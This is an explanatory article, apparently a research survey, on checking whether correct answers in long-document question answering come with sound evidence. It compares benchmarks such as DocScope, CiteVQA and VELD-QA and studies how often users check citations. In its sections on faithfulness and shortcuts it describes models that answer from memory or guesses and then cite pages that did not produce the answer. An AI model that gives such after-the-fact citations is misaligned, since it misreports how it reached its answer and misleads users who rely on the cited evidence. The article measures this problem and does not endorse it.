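# Checking the evidence behind correct answers in long-document question answering

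## What an evidence chain is and what answer accuracy leaves out

Long-document question answering means answering a question from a document of tens or hundreds of pages, usually a PDF that mixes text, tables, charts and figures. Most current systems are built around a multimodal model, a language model that takes page images as well as text and so can read a bar chart or the layout of a table. Some systems give the model the whole document, while others first search for a few promising pages and give it only those.

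An answer tends to rest on very little of the document. In *VELD-QA*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 15,000 human-written questions over 5,859 real PDFs. The pages holding the evidence made up a median of 1.7% of a document's pages, or about two pages in a 100-page report. A reader who wants to check an answer needs to know which pages hold the evidence, and can't learn that from the answer alone.

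An evidence chain consists of the pages, regions and facts that together support an answer and let a reader check it. Xiang, Guan and colleagues argue in *DocTrace* (2026) that an accurate answer is not enough in work such as financial auditing or medical analysis, because users must also be able to inspect how each conclusion follows from the evidence.

### The four parts of a trajectory

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DocScope*, gave the chain a compact notation. DocScope is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with reference answers on which researchers compare systems; it has 1,124 questions over 273 documents. Given a document of N pages and a question, the model must write out

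y = (P, R, F, a)

The four parts run from coarse to fine, and each lets a reader check something different:

- P is the set of evidence pages, a subset of the page numbers 1 to N. Where in the document is the evidence?
- R is the set of evidence regions. Each region is a page number from P together with a bounding box, a rectangle [x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂] given by its top-left and bottom-right corners. The coordinates run from 0 to 1 across and down the page, so [0, 0, 1, 0.5] is the top half. What should the reader look at on that page?
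- F is the set of factual statements the model takes from those regions. What did the model understand the region to say?
- a is the final answer. Does it follow from the facts?

F is needed even when the regions are known, because a box shows only the location a model cites. A model can box the right table cell but misread the number in it, and that error is visible only if the model also writes down the fact it read.

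The trajectory is the whole output y. It records only what the model wrote, not the internal process that produced it, so a model could reach its answer first and select the pages and boxes afterwards.

An evaluator scores a trajectory by comparing it with reference pages, regions and facts. These are called the gold evidence and written P\*, R\* and F\*, and the reference answer is written a\*. Trajectory-level evaluation scores every part of the trajectory this way, not only the answer a.

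Feng and colleagues consider an output unverifiable if its evidence chain has a missing page, an imprecise region, or a hallucinated or missing fact, even when the answer is right. This strict definition is reasonable, but in practice some of these errors hinder a reader far more than others. A reader can still find the right table from a box drawn one row too low, but a wrong page number in a long report won't help them find it. This is a good reason to score the parts of the chain separately before reaching an overall verdict.

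### A running example

In a hypothetical case, a company publishes a 60-page annual report, and someone asks a system for the northern division's revenue per employee. A table on page 14 gives the division's revenue as 48.0 million euros, and page 41 gives its headcount as 320. The system answers 150,000 euros, which is the revenue divided by the headcount.

The system also states both figures correctly on the way to its answer, but neither citation supports its figure. For the revenue, it cites page 14 but draws its box around the southern division's row. For the headcount, it cites page 6, a letter that gives no divisional headcount.

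| Part | Gold evidence | System's output |
|---|---|---|
| Pages (P) | 14 and 41 | 14 and 6 |
| Regions (R) | Northern division's row on page 14; headcount figure on page 41 | Southern division's row on page 14; a passage of the letter on page 6 |
| Facts (F) | Revenue of 48.0 million euros (page 14); headcount of 320 (page 41) | Revenue of 48.0 million euros, cited to page 14; headcount of 320, cited to page 6 |
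| Answer (a) | 150,000 euros | 150,000 euros |

A reader who follows these directions finds the wrong division's revenue in the box on page 14 and no headcount on page 6. She might reject a correct answer, or she might search the report until she reaches page 41, which is work the system should have done for her.

### How benchmarks came to score answers alone

These faulty citations would not have lowered the system's score on the main long-document benchmarks of 2024. The history below explains why answer accuracy became the standard measure, although current models have surpassed most of the scores it reports.

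This line of work began with questions about single pages. For *DocVQA*, Mathew, Karatzas and Jawahar (2020) collected 50,000 questions on 12,767 page images and told the question writers to copy each answer verbatim from the page. They scored systems by exact match and by Average Normalized Levenshtein Similarity, a string-similarity measure that allows for small text-recognition errors. They did not ask for evidence and had little reason to, because each answer was copied from a single page and checking it took little more than finding it there.

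Evidence was scored early on, but in a separate task from answers. *Document Visual Question Answering Challenge 2020* (2020) describes a contest with two tracks. In one, systems answered questions about single pages and were scored on their answers. In the other, the questions covered a whole collection of documents, and systems could give answers but were ranked only on how well they retrieved the evidence.

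Two multi-page datasets then paired answers with evidence at the page level. Tito, Karatzas and Valveny (2022), in *Hierarchical multimodal transformers for Multi-Page DocVQA*, took the DocVQA questions and restored the surrounding pages, up to 20 per document. Their model predicted both the answer and the page containing it, and they proposed the page prediction as a kind of explanation. The model predicted the right page for 79.2% of questions and the right answer for 48.3%. Some correct answers came with a wrong page, which Tito and colleagues attributed to bias learned in training. They may well be right, but their evidence is weak. One component of the model generates the answer and a separate one predicts the page, so a mismatch shows that the two disagree but not where the answer came from.

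*SlideVQA* (Tanaka, Nishida and colleagues, 2023) made evidence part of the required output. Given a deck of 20 slides, a system had to answer the question and select the slides that supported the answer, and a joint score penalised failure on either. The paper's best model matched the reference answer exactly on 33.5% of test questions, but its joint exact-match score was 28.0%, so roughly a sixth of its right answers came with the wrong set of slides. The evidence check covered only whole slides. Workers also drew some 890,000 boxes around titles, tables, captions and other layout elements, but these boxes don't mark which part of a slide supports an answer.

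Benchmarks with documents of realistic length dropped the joint score. Ma, Zang and colleagues, in *MMLONGBENCH-DOC* (2024), wrote or revised 1,082 questions over 135 documents averaging 47.5 pages. They recorded the evidence pages for every answerable question, but used them to break down the results, for instance to compare questions that need one page with questions that need several. Deng, Yuan and colleagues, in *LongDocURL* (2024), built 2,325 questions over documents averaging 85.6 pages. They also knew where the evidence was, and gave models that could not take in the full document a 30-page window around it. This makes the evidence easier to find than in ordinary use, where the model would have to search the whole document.

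The scoring procedure explains much of why answer accuracy leaves out the evidence. By 2024 models wrote long, discursive replies, and there was no settled way to grade them. Both groups therefore let the model write freely, had GPT-4o reduce the reply to a short answer, and scored that answer with fixed rules. The reduction removed whatever the model had written about pages or tables, so in the running example only "150,000 euros" would remain.

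GPT-4o led both benchmarks in 2024, with an F1 score (which balances precision against recall) of 44.9% on MMLongBench-Doc and a score of 64.5 on LongDocURL. By August 2026, Xiang and colleagues had reached 52.9% accuracy on MMLongBench-Doc with a much smaller model of 8 billion parameters; they list GPT-4o at 42.8%. Both datasets are hard to convert into tests of evidence. De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) note in *DocAttriBench* that MMLongBench-Doc has no bounding boxes and that many of LongDocURL's are misaligned with the content. They added boxes to both automatically, but their method handles only questions with a single evidence region on one page and discards doubtful cases. It kept 276 questions from MMLongBench-Doc and 688 from LongDocURL.

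Other researchers scored citations in these years, but Feng and colleagues point out that most of this work used evidence the researchers had selected or retrieved in advance. In that setup, the model never has to search a full document.

### What the answer score hides

Answer scores have since risen a lot. In October 2026, Sourati and colleagues reported 79.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 75.4% for GPT-6 Astra when the models worked through the entire PDF, with half credit for partly correct answers. A high answer score could replace a check of the evidence only if the evidence improved along with the answers.

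*CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that models with similar answer accuracy can differ widely in how reliably they cite their evidence. It required every answer to come with a box marking the cited passage, and scored 20 models both on the answer and on Strict Attributed Accuracy, a joint measure that credits a sample only if the answer and citation are both correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Qwen3.6-Plus scored 86.1 and 85.9 out of 100 on answers, but 76.0 and 17.5 on the joint measure. Someone comparing only their answers would have had no reason to prefer either model, although a reader could usually follow Gemini's citations to the evidence and usually could not follow Qwen's. Part of the gap may reflect trouble with writing coordinates rather than with finding the passage, but wrong coordinates still send the reader to the wrong place.

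DocScope, also from May 2026, reports a similar result. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate of any model, with complete evidence chains for 29% of its correct answers.

### Correct, verifiable, faithful

An answer is correct if it agrees with the reference answer, verifiable if a reader can confirm it from the cited evidence, and faithful if the system relied on that evidence to reach it. People often use "grounded" or "trustworthy" for all three properties, and a few invented cases show why that causes trouble.

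A correct answer is not always verifiable, as the revenue example shows. A model can also answer correctly without using the document. When Sourati and colleagues gave the models only the question, Claude Opus 5.5 still scored 21.4%.

An answer can be verifiable without being faithful. For example, a model asked when a famous company was founded might recall the year from its training data, then look for a page that mentions the same year and cite it. A reader who finds the year on that page has good reason to accept the answer, but she hasn't learned how the model got it or how it would handle a company that wasn't in its training data.

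An answer can be verifiable and still be wrong. For example, a repair manual might give a bolt's tightening torque as 40 newton metres on page 12 and correct it to 45 on an errata sheet at the back. If a system answers 40 and draws a box around the line on page 12, a reader who checks that line will confirm a wrong answer. The cited evidence supports the answer but is incomplete because it omits the errata sheet. Gold evidence therefore has to include every page that bears on the answer, not just one that supports it.

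A faithful answer, one that relies on the evidence it cites, can still be both wrong and unsupported by that evidence. For example, a model may find and cite the right cell in a scanned table but misread a blurred 3 as an 8. A reader who opens the page will see that the number does not match.

Checking correctness requires a reference answer, and checking verifiability requires the cited pages and a person or model to read them. Faithfulness is harder to measure because it concerns what happened inside the system, and the trajectory is only the system's own account of that. Xiang and colleagues observe that optimising a model for the final answer alone does not guarantee that its reasoning is faithful to the document.

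Sometimes the output itself shows that a citation is unfaithful. In the running example, the figure of 320 cannot have come from page 6, because page 6 does not contain it. The revenue citation is harder to judge. The system may have read the northern row correctly and drawn its box badly, or it may have taken the 48.0 million from another page and cited the table because revenue figures are usually in such tables. The trajectory would be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires an intervention, such as hiding the cited evidence to see whether the answer changes.

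## How a system reaches a correct answer without sound evidence

A system can reach a correct answer with faulty evidence in several ways, which differ in how much of the document it used. It may have ignored the document and answered from memory or by guessing, or it may have read everything it needed and then cited the wrong place. An auditor has to tell these cases apart because a test that exposes one often misses the others.

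### Answering without the document

Suppose a 90-page report on the ozone layer gives the signing date of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, on page 52. A model asked for the year can correctly answer 1987 from its training data, since many other texts mention it. The output format requires a citation, so the model cites page 3, which is on the same topic but doesn't support the answer because it mentions the treaty without a date.

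A model may also have memorized the document itself during training. CiteVQA's PDFs come mostly from Common Crawl, a public web archive that AI developers also use for training, and DocScope's come from a public collection of PDFs. If a model's training data included some of these pages, it could repeat a figure without finding it in the document.

A system can also guess correctly without using any evidence from the document. If a question asks whether the bar for exports is taller than the bar for imports, a blind guess is right half the time. The wording of a question can improve these odds. "In which quarter did toy sales peak?" has four possible answers, but common knowledge about Christmas shopping suggests the fourth. The system can then cite any chart of quarterly sales, even one that doesn't show toys.

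Sourati and colleagues measured how well models can answer VELD-QA questions by memory and guessing. In October 2026 they reported nine models' scores on 1,452 test questions in several settings, including with no document and with every page.

| Model | Question only (%) | All pages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 | 79.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.0 | 72.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.9 | 75.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 18.1 | 78.9 |
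| Grok 4.20 | 16.5 | 56.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.1 | 28.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2 | 56.0 |
| MUSE Glimmer 30B | 13.2 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.6 | 46.1 |

A language model graded the answers and gave half credit for partly correct ones. A score of 20% could therefore mean that 20% of the answers were fully correct, or that 40% were partly correct and none were fully correct.

Without the document, scores varied widely by question type. No model scored above 4.2% on questions about tables, which usually ask for something specific. Tables make up 37% of the test questions, so Claude Opus 5.5 must have averaged more than 30% on the rest, which concern charts and complex page layouts. Sourati and colleagues attribute this partly to chart questions that offer only two choices.

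Claude Opus 5.5's score of 21.4% without the document is an unreliable measure of how many answers it had memorised. Lucky guesses, half credit and general knowledge not specific to the document all raise the figure. Gemma 3 12B, a small model, roughly matched Gemini 2.5 Pro without the document but scored only half as much with it, which suggests that the question-only score measures more than stored knowledge. The figure could also understate memorisation, because a model may decline to answer without the document but rely on memory when it has the document and can't find the right page.

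The question-only score, which a model gets by answering without the document, doesn't measure the evidence gap, the share of correct answers that lack sound evidence. A model that could have guessed an answer may still read the right page and cite it properly once it has the document. And many badly supported answers depend on reading the document, so a question-only test misses them.

### Answering from part of the evidence

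Some questions are meant to require several pieces of evidence but can be answered from one. For example, answering "Where is the company's largest supplier based?" is meant to require a table on page 20 that identifies the largest supplier and a passage on page 55 that gives its location. But if page 55 mentions only one supplier, a model can skip the table and answer with the only location it finds, citing page 55 alone. A reader can confirm from that page that the supplier is based in Gdańsk, but not that it is the largest.

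Researchers call questions that combine several facts "multi-hop", with one hop for each step. Around 2019, they documented such shortcuts in HotpotQA, a text-only dataset of these questions. *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) recounts that early analyses found single-hop solutions to many HotpotQA questions, and that systems could also find answers by matching words between the question and a passage. Later datasets tried to block these routes. MuSiQue, for example, assembled questions from connected single-hop questions and filtered out those that did not require the connection.

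Tao and colleagues tested whether the problem persists in current models. They took questions that a model had answered correctly with the full text, deleted the evidence for one hop at a time, and asked again. Their measure, the Behavioral Necessity Rate, is the share of these deletions that stopped the model from giving the correct answer, averaged so that every question counts equally:

BNR = average over correctly answered questions of (deletions that break the answer ÷ deletions tried)

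If a model can still answer a two-hop question without the first hop but not without the second, that question contributes one half. A model that needed every hop for every answer would score 100%.

After evidence was deleted, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max lost the correct answer an average of 16.6% of the time on HotpotQA, 17.0% on a similar dataset called 2WikiMultiHopQA, and 27.4% on MuSiQue. On HotpotQA, they still answered correctly after about five in six deletions. Deleting a similar amount of background text barely changed accuracy, so the failures came from losing the evidence, not from the disruption of deleting text.

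A low rate shows that the model did not need the deleted passage, but it doesn't show what the model used instead. It could have remembered the answer, taken a shorter path to it or found the same fact in another passage. The questions are also text-only, so the percentages may not apply to PDFs full of charts and tables. The result is still a warning about any long-document benchmark that treats a list of gold pages as proof that a question requires them all. Sourati and colleagues count how many VELD-QA questions cite several pages, but they say this does not prove that each cited item is necessary.

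Tao and colleagues also showed that question design can close most of these routes. They replaced real names with invented ones, which makes recall much harder, and added complete rival paths leading to wrong answers. In one of their examples, a man's son and nephew have each written a manuscript, and the two manuscripts are in different museums. A model asked about the son's manuscript can't rely on naming the only museum in the text. On the rebuilt MuSiQue questions, the rate rose from 27.4% to 94.4%, while the models still answered 68.5% to 83.5% correctly. About two-thirds of their wrong answers matched the end of a rival path. The supplier question could be repaired in the same way by listing several suppliers' locations on page 55. Benchmark makers who use real PDFs can't add that text, but they can choose questions for which the document already contains rival paths.

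### Finding the same fact elsewhere

Long documents often state the same fact in more than one place. In the running example, the northern division's revenue of 48.0 million euros might appear in the table on page 14 and again in a summary on page 3. If the system reads the summary and cites page 3, a reader can confirm the figure there. But an evaluator whose gold evidence lists only page 14 would wrongly reject the citation because the gold evidence is incomplete.

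A repeated figure doesn't always support the answer, though. Page 9 might also contain the figure 48.0 million, but as the division's target for the following year. If a system cites page 9, a hurried reader could easily miss that the number there refers to a different fact.

Feng and colleagues had four annotators review 150 cases from three models' outputs on DocScope to check whether the gold evidence had left out a page that mattered. In 16 cases, the cited page was a valid duplicate, meaning that it also supported the answer although the gold evidence was already sufficient. In 109, the page was only related to the topic, and in 21, the model had treated unsupported or contradictory content as evidence. Valid duplicates are thus common enough to distort a score, but they account for only a small part of the citations that disagree with the gold evidence.

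### Reading correctly and citing the wrong place

A system can also read the right passage, answer correctly, and then give the wrong page number or coordinates, especially if it writes the citation after the answer. This may explain the misplaced revenue box in the running example.

DocScope reports many correct answers with incomplete evidence. For each correct answer, Feng and colleagues recorded whether the pages, regions and facts were complete. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 591 correct answers, and in 44% of them the pages and facts were complete but the regions were not, so the boxes would not have led a reader to all the evidence. This was the most common outcome for five of the six proprietary models they tested.

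An experiment on CiteVQA supports the idea that reading a document and showing where the answer came from are partly separate skills. When Ma and colleagues halved the number of pixels in the page images they gave to Qwen3-VL-235B, its answer score fell only from 72.3 to 66.8, but its score for answers with sound citations fell from 22.5 to 11.8.

### Errors that cancel out

Sometimes a system misreads the evidence and still arrives at the right answer. Suppose it reads the northern division's revenue as 45.0 million euros instead of 48.0 million, and its headcount as 300 instead of 320. Both figures are 6.25% too low, so dividing revenue by headcount still gives the correct 150,000 euros per employee. Similarly, a system asked how many charts a report contains may miss one, count another twice and report the correct total.

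Some answers are too coarse to reveal an error in the extracted facts. If a question asks which of two divisions earned more, and the southern division earned 30 million, a system that misreads the other division's 48.0 million as 43.0 million still picks the right division.

Exact cancellation is probably rare, since it takes two errors of the right size. DocScope, CiteVQA and VELD-QA do not count it separately. The closest figure comes from DocScope, where 3% to 10% of the proprietary models' correct answers had complete pages and regions but incomplete facts. That group also includes answers for which the model failed to write down a fact, so the figure is not a rate of cancelling errors.

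### What blind tests filter out

Models can answer some questions without the document, so many benchmark makers remove those questions before testing. For DocScope, Feng and colleagues tried the questions without the documents on six models (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and discarded the questions the models could answer. Ma and colleagues did the same for CiteVQA with one model, Qwen3-VL-235B.

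Filtering with six models works better than filtering with one, because the models have different training data and one may answer a question that another can't. But any such filter depends on which models were used and when, and a newer model may recall answers that none of the six could. The filter can also favor some tested models over others. GPT-5.4 helped to filter DocScope and was then tested on it, so the questions it could answer without the document had already been removed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were not used in the filtering, so the test may still include a few questions they can answer without the document.

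The larger weakness is that these filters remove questions that can be answered without the document but keep those that can be answered from part of it. The supplier question would pass, because no model could name the city without seeing page 55. Feng and colleagues found incomplete evidence chains on DocScope, all for questions that had passed the six-model test.

For CiteVQA, Ma and colleagues hid each piece of evidence in turn from a strong model, labelled a piece "crucial" if the model then failed, and discarded questions with no crucial piece. This ensures that each remaining question depends on something in the document, but one crucial piece is enough to keep a question. Questions have 2.57 pieces of evidence on average, of which about 1.57 are crucial, as calculated from the dataset's totals. For a typical question, the model could do without one of the listed pieces.

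*Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) applies a "single-evidence shortcut filter" to training data for multi-hop questions. It also adds misleading passages that share names or relations with the true chain of evidence but lead to a wrong conclusion.

The table below shows which causes each kind of test can reveal. The second test removes one piece of gold evidence at a time and checks whether the answer stays correct.

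| Cause of the correct answer | Revealed by a test without the document? | Revealed by removing gold evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Recall from training data | Usually | Usually |
| Guess | If the guess succeeds again | If the guess succeeds again |
| Shortcut through part of the evidence | No | Yes, when the skipped piece is removed |
| Same fact elsewhere in the document | No | Yes, but the citation may be sound |
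| Correct reading, wrong citation | No | No |
| Errors that cancel out | No | No |

Neither test detects the error when a system reads the gold evidence correctly but cites it wrongly, because the answer did depend on that evidence. Without it, the system fails to answer correctly, just as it would if the citation were correct. Finding the error requires checking the citation against the page.

### Why users have more to lose than benchmark scores suggest

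A benchmark scores answers against a key, so a lucky answer earns the same credit as a well-supported one. Users have no key and can judge an answer only by the evidence the system cites.

Suppose a system answers 100 benchmark questions and gets 80 right. Its citations fail to support 30 of the correct answers and all 20 of the wrong ones. Although the benchmark accuracy is 80% in both cases, a user who checks every citation and rejects unsupported answers will discard 30 correct answers, while a user who accepts every answer will believe 20 wrong ones.

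Success without sound evidence also transfers badly to new documents. A system that has memorized figures from well-known companies' published reports will do well on a benchmark built from such reports, but its memory won't help with a private contract. The benchmark score will then overstate how well the system handles private documents at work.

The harm from bad citations depends on whether people check them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot in March 2024 and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Participants could hover over a citation to see its web address, which the researchers counted as a check. They checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or about 10%, although 42% of the participants who saw citations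 checked at least once.

For some participants, Ding and colleagues replaced the citations with random ones taken from other people's questions. Their abstract states that citations raised trust even when they were random, but the detailed results are more mixed. Participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones. When they had checked a random citation, their average trust was 7.55, no higher than the 7.73 for answers without citations. A wrong citation may therefore make an answer more credible mainly until someone checks it, which participants in this experiment seldom did.

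A small study of newer systems also found little checking. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Students engaged most with ChatGPT's references, hovering over about 22% of them and clicking on about 12%. Satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with less accurate references. Twelve students are too few for a firm estimate, but they checked few references even though they had been asked to judge accuracy.

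People may check more when a task gives them conflicting sources. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool. This figure is comparable with the 42% in Ding and colleagues' study, which also counts people who checked at least once, but not with the 10%. Checking didn't always help, since some participants used the chatbot to verify its own claims.

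All three studies concern general chatbots. An auditor with the PDF already open can check a citation more easily than most chatbot users and has more reason to, so she would presumably check more often. But none of the studies tested this, so a designer can't assume that users will catch bad citations.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 people chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine, some with sources or a statement of the chatbot's confidence. These additions had a small effect on how people perceived the answers, and the effect disappeared once the researchers revealed whether the answer was correct. Someone asking about a contract or an annual report usually doesn't find out whether the answer is correct, or finds out only after acting on it, so a mistaken impression might last.

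## Building the reference evidence

Someone has to prepare the gold evidence before an evaluator can score citations, and mistakes in that evidence look like mistakes by the system.

Benchmark makers can start with a question and search the document for all the relevant evidence, or they can start with a passage or table and write a question about it. Starting with the passage or table takes less work because they already have the evidence. But they can miss other passages that support the same answer, since they don't have to read the rest of the document.

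### Marking evidence by hand

For DocScope, Feng and colleagues had a model write the questions and people find the evidence. They chose English PDFs of 35 to 100 pages that mix text, tables and figures. A program selected consecutive pages dense with information from each PDF, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote questions from images of those pages. After automatic filtering, including the test without the document, 1,300 questions remained.

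Thirteen trained annotators then took 100 to 120 questions each. For each question, the annotator selected the relevant pages, drew boxes around the supporting regions, wrote down the facts in them and gave the answer. Annotators could consult the output of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite when checking their work. Two senior adjudicators from outside the team reviewed everything, and their review changed 48 answers. Annotators and adjudicators dropped 135 questions as too specialised, incomprehensible or unreasonable, and a screen for personal data removed 41 more. That left 1,124 questions on 273 documents, which average 51.3 pages.

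Of these questions, 649 need evidence from several pages, 397 need evidence from one page, and 78 have no answer in the document. Questions have about four regions and five facts on average.

The annotation stage took 260 person-hours, or 12 minutes per question. That is fast for searching a 50-page document and drawing four boxes, even if an annotator handled several questions on the same document. It also left little time for two people to annotate the same question independently, so the adjudicators' review was the main safeguard.

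Feng and colleagues take the small number of changed answers as a sign of high annotation quality. It is good evidence about the answers but weaker evidence about the pages and boxes, since an annotator can miss a page and still get the answer right. A smaller concern is the use of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which Feng and colleagues later tested on DocScope. Any page an annotator accepted on the model's suggestion would favour it in that test. An auditor can avoid this by consulting only models she doesn't plan to test.

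### Assembling evidence automatically

Ma and colleagues considered manual annotation too expensive and too inconsistent, so they built CiteVQA with software:

1. A parser, a program that recovers a document's layout, cuts each page into elements such as paragraphs, tables and figures. It records the text and coordinates of each element.
2. A model acting as an agent, which can search and open pages by itself, collects related elements into an "evidence package". Its instructions ask for at least two pages and two types of element.
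3. A model writes a question and answer from the package, following a template distilled from questions in existing datasets. The finance domain alone has 138 templates.
4. Another model tries to answer from the package without seeing the full document. If it fails, the question goes.
5. The software applies the masking test described earlier, hiding one element at a time. An element is crucial if a model fails without it, and questions with no crucial element also go.

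The resulting dataset has 1,897 questions on 711 English and Chinese PDFs averaging 40.6 pages. About half the questions concern a single document, and the rest come with a group of related documents. Building the dataset mainly takes computing power, which Ma and colleagues acknowledge is a barrier to repeating the work on a large scale.

Step 4 tests whether the package is sufficient, and step 5 tests whether each element is necessary. Neither step compares the finished package with the rest of the document. Ma and colleagues had experts audit 200 sampled questions, and the experts rated the evidence 4.91 out of 5 on average. But the scoring guide defined the rating as how well the listed evidence supports the answer, so a high rating doesn't rule out equally good evidence on another page.

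### What masking one element at a time misses

In the running example, suppose the revenue appears in both the table on page 14 (element A) and the summary on page 3 (element B), but the headcount appears only on page 41 (element C).

If the question asks only for the division's revenue, the package might contain A and B, which both give the figure. The model can still find it when either element is hidden, so neither is crucial. CiteVQA therefore discards the question, even though a reader could confirm the answer in two places.

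Other packages lead to different errors:

| Question | Package | Crucial elements | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | A, B | None | CiteVQA discards the question |
| Revenue per employee | A, B, C | C | A system can cite every crucial element without citing the revenue |
| Revenue per employee | A, C | A, C | A system that cites B and C appears to miss half the crucial evidence |

Evidence is "crucial" only relative to the rest of the package, as the last row shows. The table seems indispensable there because the agent overlooked the summary in the document, which could replace it.

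A little set notation makes the problem clearer. Call a set of elements sufficient if a model can answer from it, and minimal if removing any element would make it insufficient. For revenue per employee, the minimal sufficient sets are {A, C} and {B, C}. As long as extra evidence never confuses the model, the crucial elements are exactly those that all the minimal sufficient sets share:

{A, C} ∩ {B, C} = {C}

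The label is correct for C, but it doesn't record that the answer also needs either A or B. Masking A and B together would reveal this, because the model would then have no source for the revenue. A package of n elements has 2ⁿ − 1 possible groups to mask, so three elements give 7 groups, and ten elements, the most in any CiteVQA question, give 1,023. Packages average 2.57 elements, so testing every group would be practical for most questions, though it wouldn't find a duplicate outside the package.

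Discarding questions also affects what the benchmark covers. Annual reports often repeat their most important figures in a summary, a table and the main text. If the agent collects several copies of a figure, a question about that figure is more likely to be discarded than one about a figure in a footnote.

The result of the masking test also depends on the model used. A model may have memorized the answer and give it despite the mask, or an unrelated mistake may make an unnecessary element look necessary. Repeating the test with a second model would catch some of these cases.

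Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *XL-DocBench*, used a similar test on whole chapters and sections of very long professional documents. They kept a question only if a model judged it unanswerable whenever any one of the selected sections was missing. They state that this doesn't prove the evidence set is minimal, and they had 194 experts with access to the full documents mark the final pages. The software had proposed an average of 9.13 evidence pages per question, while the experts marked 2.30. This suggests that automatically selected evidence can be far too broad when the software works with whole sections. The experts approved 2,104 of the 3,550 generated questions, and Wei and colleagues then removed the easier ones, leaving 1,519.

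### Writing questions from chosen evidence

For VELD-QA, Sourati and colleagues employed three teams of annotators, with 19 people working on charts, 33 on tables and 26 on complex page layouts. Each team wrote 5,000 questions. The table team selected three tables in nearly every document, copied them by hand into spreadsheets and wrote questions about them. The layout team chose its evidence from candidate pages that a parser had selected. Reviewers checked every question once and a sample a second time.

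The evidence includes descriptions of the cited charts, tables and other elements. For complex layouts, it also records each element's page, type and position among similar elements, as in "second table on page 14". An evaluator can use the descriptions and transcriptions to tell whether a system failed to find a table or misread it. VELD-QA has no bounding boxes. This avoids disagreements about where a box should end, but it also means the evidence can't mark which row of a table matters.

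Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that some of the cited elements may be unnecessary. If an annotator cited both a table and a paragraph that repeats it, a system that cites only the table will seem to have missed evidence. Annotators may also have missed valid evidence themselves. The documents average 102 pages, and an annotator who writes a question from a chosen table has no particular reason to look for the same figure elsewhere.

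| | DocScope | CiteVQA | VELD-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,124 | 1,897 | 15,000 |
| PDFs | 273 | 711 | 5,859 |
| Average pages per PDF | 51.3 | 40.6 | 63.6 |
| Who wrote the questions | A model | Models | People |
| Who identified the evidence | People | A parser and models | People |
| Form of the regions | Hand-drawn boxes | Boxes around whole elements | Described elements without boxes |

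VELD-QA tests the search for evidence less than its size suggests. All its chart questions use single-page PDFs, so they don't require finding the right page. Among the other 10,000 questions, 15.4% cite more than one page, compared with 57.7% of all questions in DocScope.

### Evidence missing from the key

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assess Document Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, Shen, Wang and colleagues criticise current benchmarks for incomplete evidence labels. In the review of 150 DocScope cases described earlier, reviewers found, besides the 16 valid duplicates (10.67%), four cases (2.67%) in which the gold evidence lacked a page that the answer required. Feng and colleagues conclude that such omissions are rare.

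The percentages seem to be shares of disputed pages, not of DocScope's questions, because the cases came from the outputs of three models and the reviewers' categories all describe pages missing from the gold evidence. With only 150 cases, the share with required evidence missing could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 7%. Reviewing model outputs also can't uncover a missing page that no model cited.

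All four omissions and seven of the duplicates came from GPT-5.4's outputs, so 11 of its 50 disputed pages held good evidence, compared with six for Qwen3.5-397B and three for Gemma 4 26B. These samples are small, but stronger systems may plausibly find more of the evidence that the annotators overlooked. If so, incomplete gold evidence would lower the best systems' scores the most.

A duplicate missing from the gold evidence can lower several scores at once. If the gold pages are 14 and 41, and page 3 repeats the figure on page 14, a reader can confirm both figures from pages 3 and 41. But when a system cites those two pages, the evaluator counts page 3 as a wrong citation and page 14 as missed. DocScope scores regions and facts only on correctly found pages, so the system also gets no credit for a good box and a correct fact on page 3.

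The annotator should record two alternative evidence sets, {14, 41} and {3, 41}, and the evaluator should score the system against whichever set better matches its citations. If the annotator instead added page 3 to a single list, a system that cited only pages 14 and 41 would seem to have missed a page. CiteVQA partly addresses this problem because its joint score can also credit a citation outside the crucial evidence if a model judge finds that it supports the answer.

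Reviewing a sample of the dataset itself gives a more direct estimate of annotation errors. *VL-DocIR* (2026), which presents a benchmark for finding evidence pages, describes a manual review of 800 entries. Reviewers checked the questions and whether the listed pages were correct and necessary. They judged 93.25% of the entries entirely correct, but only 88.5% of those that draw on several documents.

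### Disagreement over boxes

Two annotators can agree that a table supports an answer and still draw very different boxes. Researchers usually measure the overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If one annotator boxes a single row of a ten-row table and another boxes the whole table, the IoU is about 0.1.

Ma and colleagues argue against hand-drawn boxes by citing an average IoU of only 0.50 between annotators of another benchmark, *ViDoRe V3* (Loison, Macé and colleagues, 2026), which has 3,099 questions over 26,000 pages. Where two or three people had marked the same page for the same question, Loison and colleagues merged each person's boxes into one zone and measured the overlap between zones. The 0.50 therefore describes agreement on the total marked area, not on individual boxes. They report that annotators typically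 agreed on the content, but some drew tight boxes while others included the surrounding context.

That explanation may not cover every case. They also report an average F1 of 0.60, where F1 is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. For any one pair of zones,

F1 = 2 × IoU ÷ (1 + IoU)

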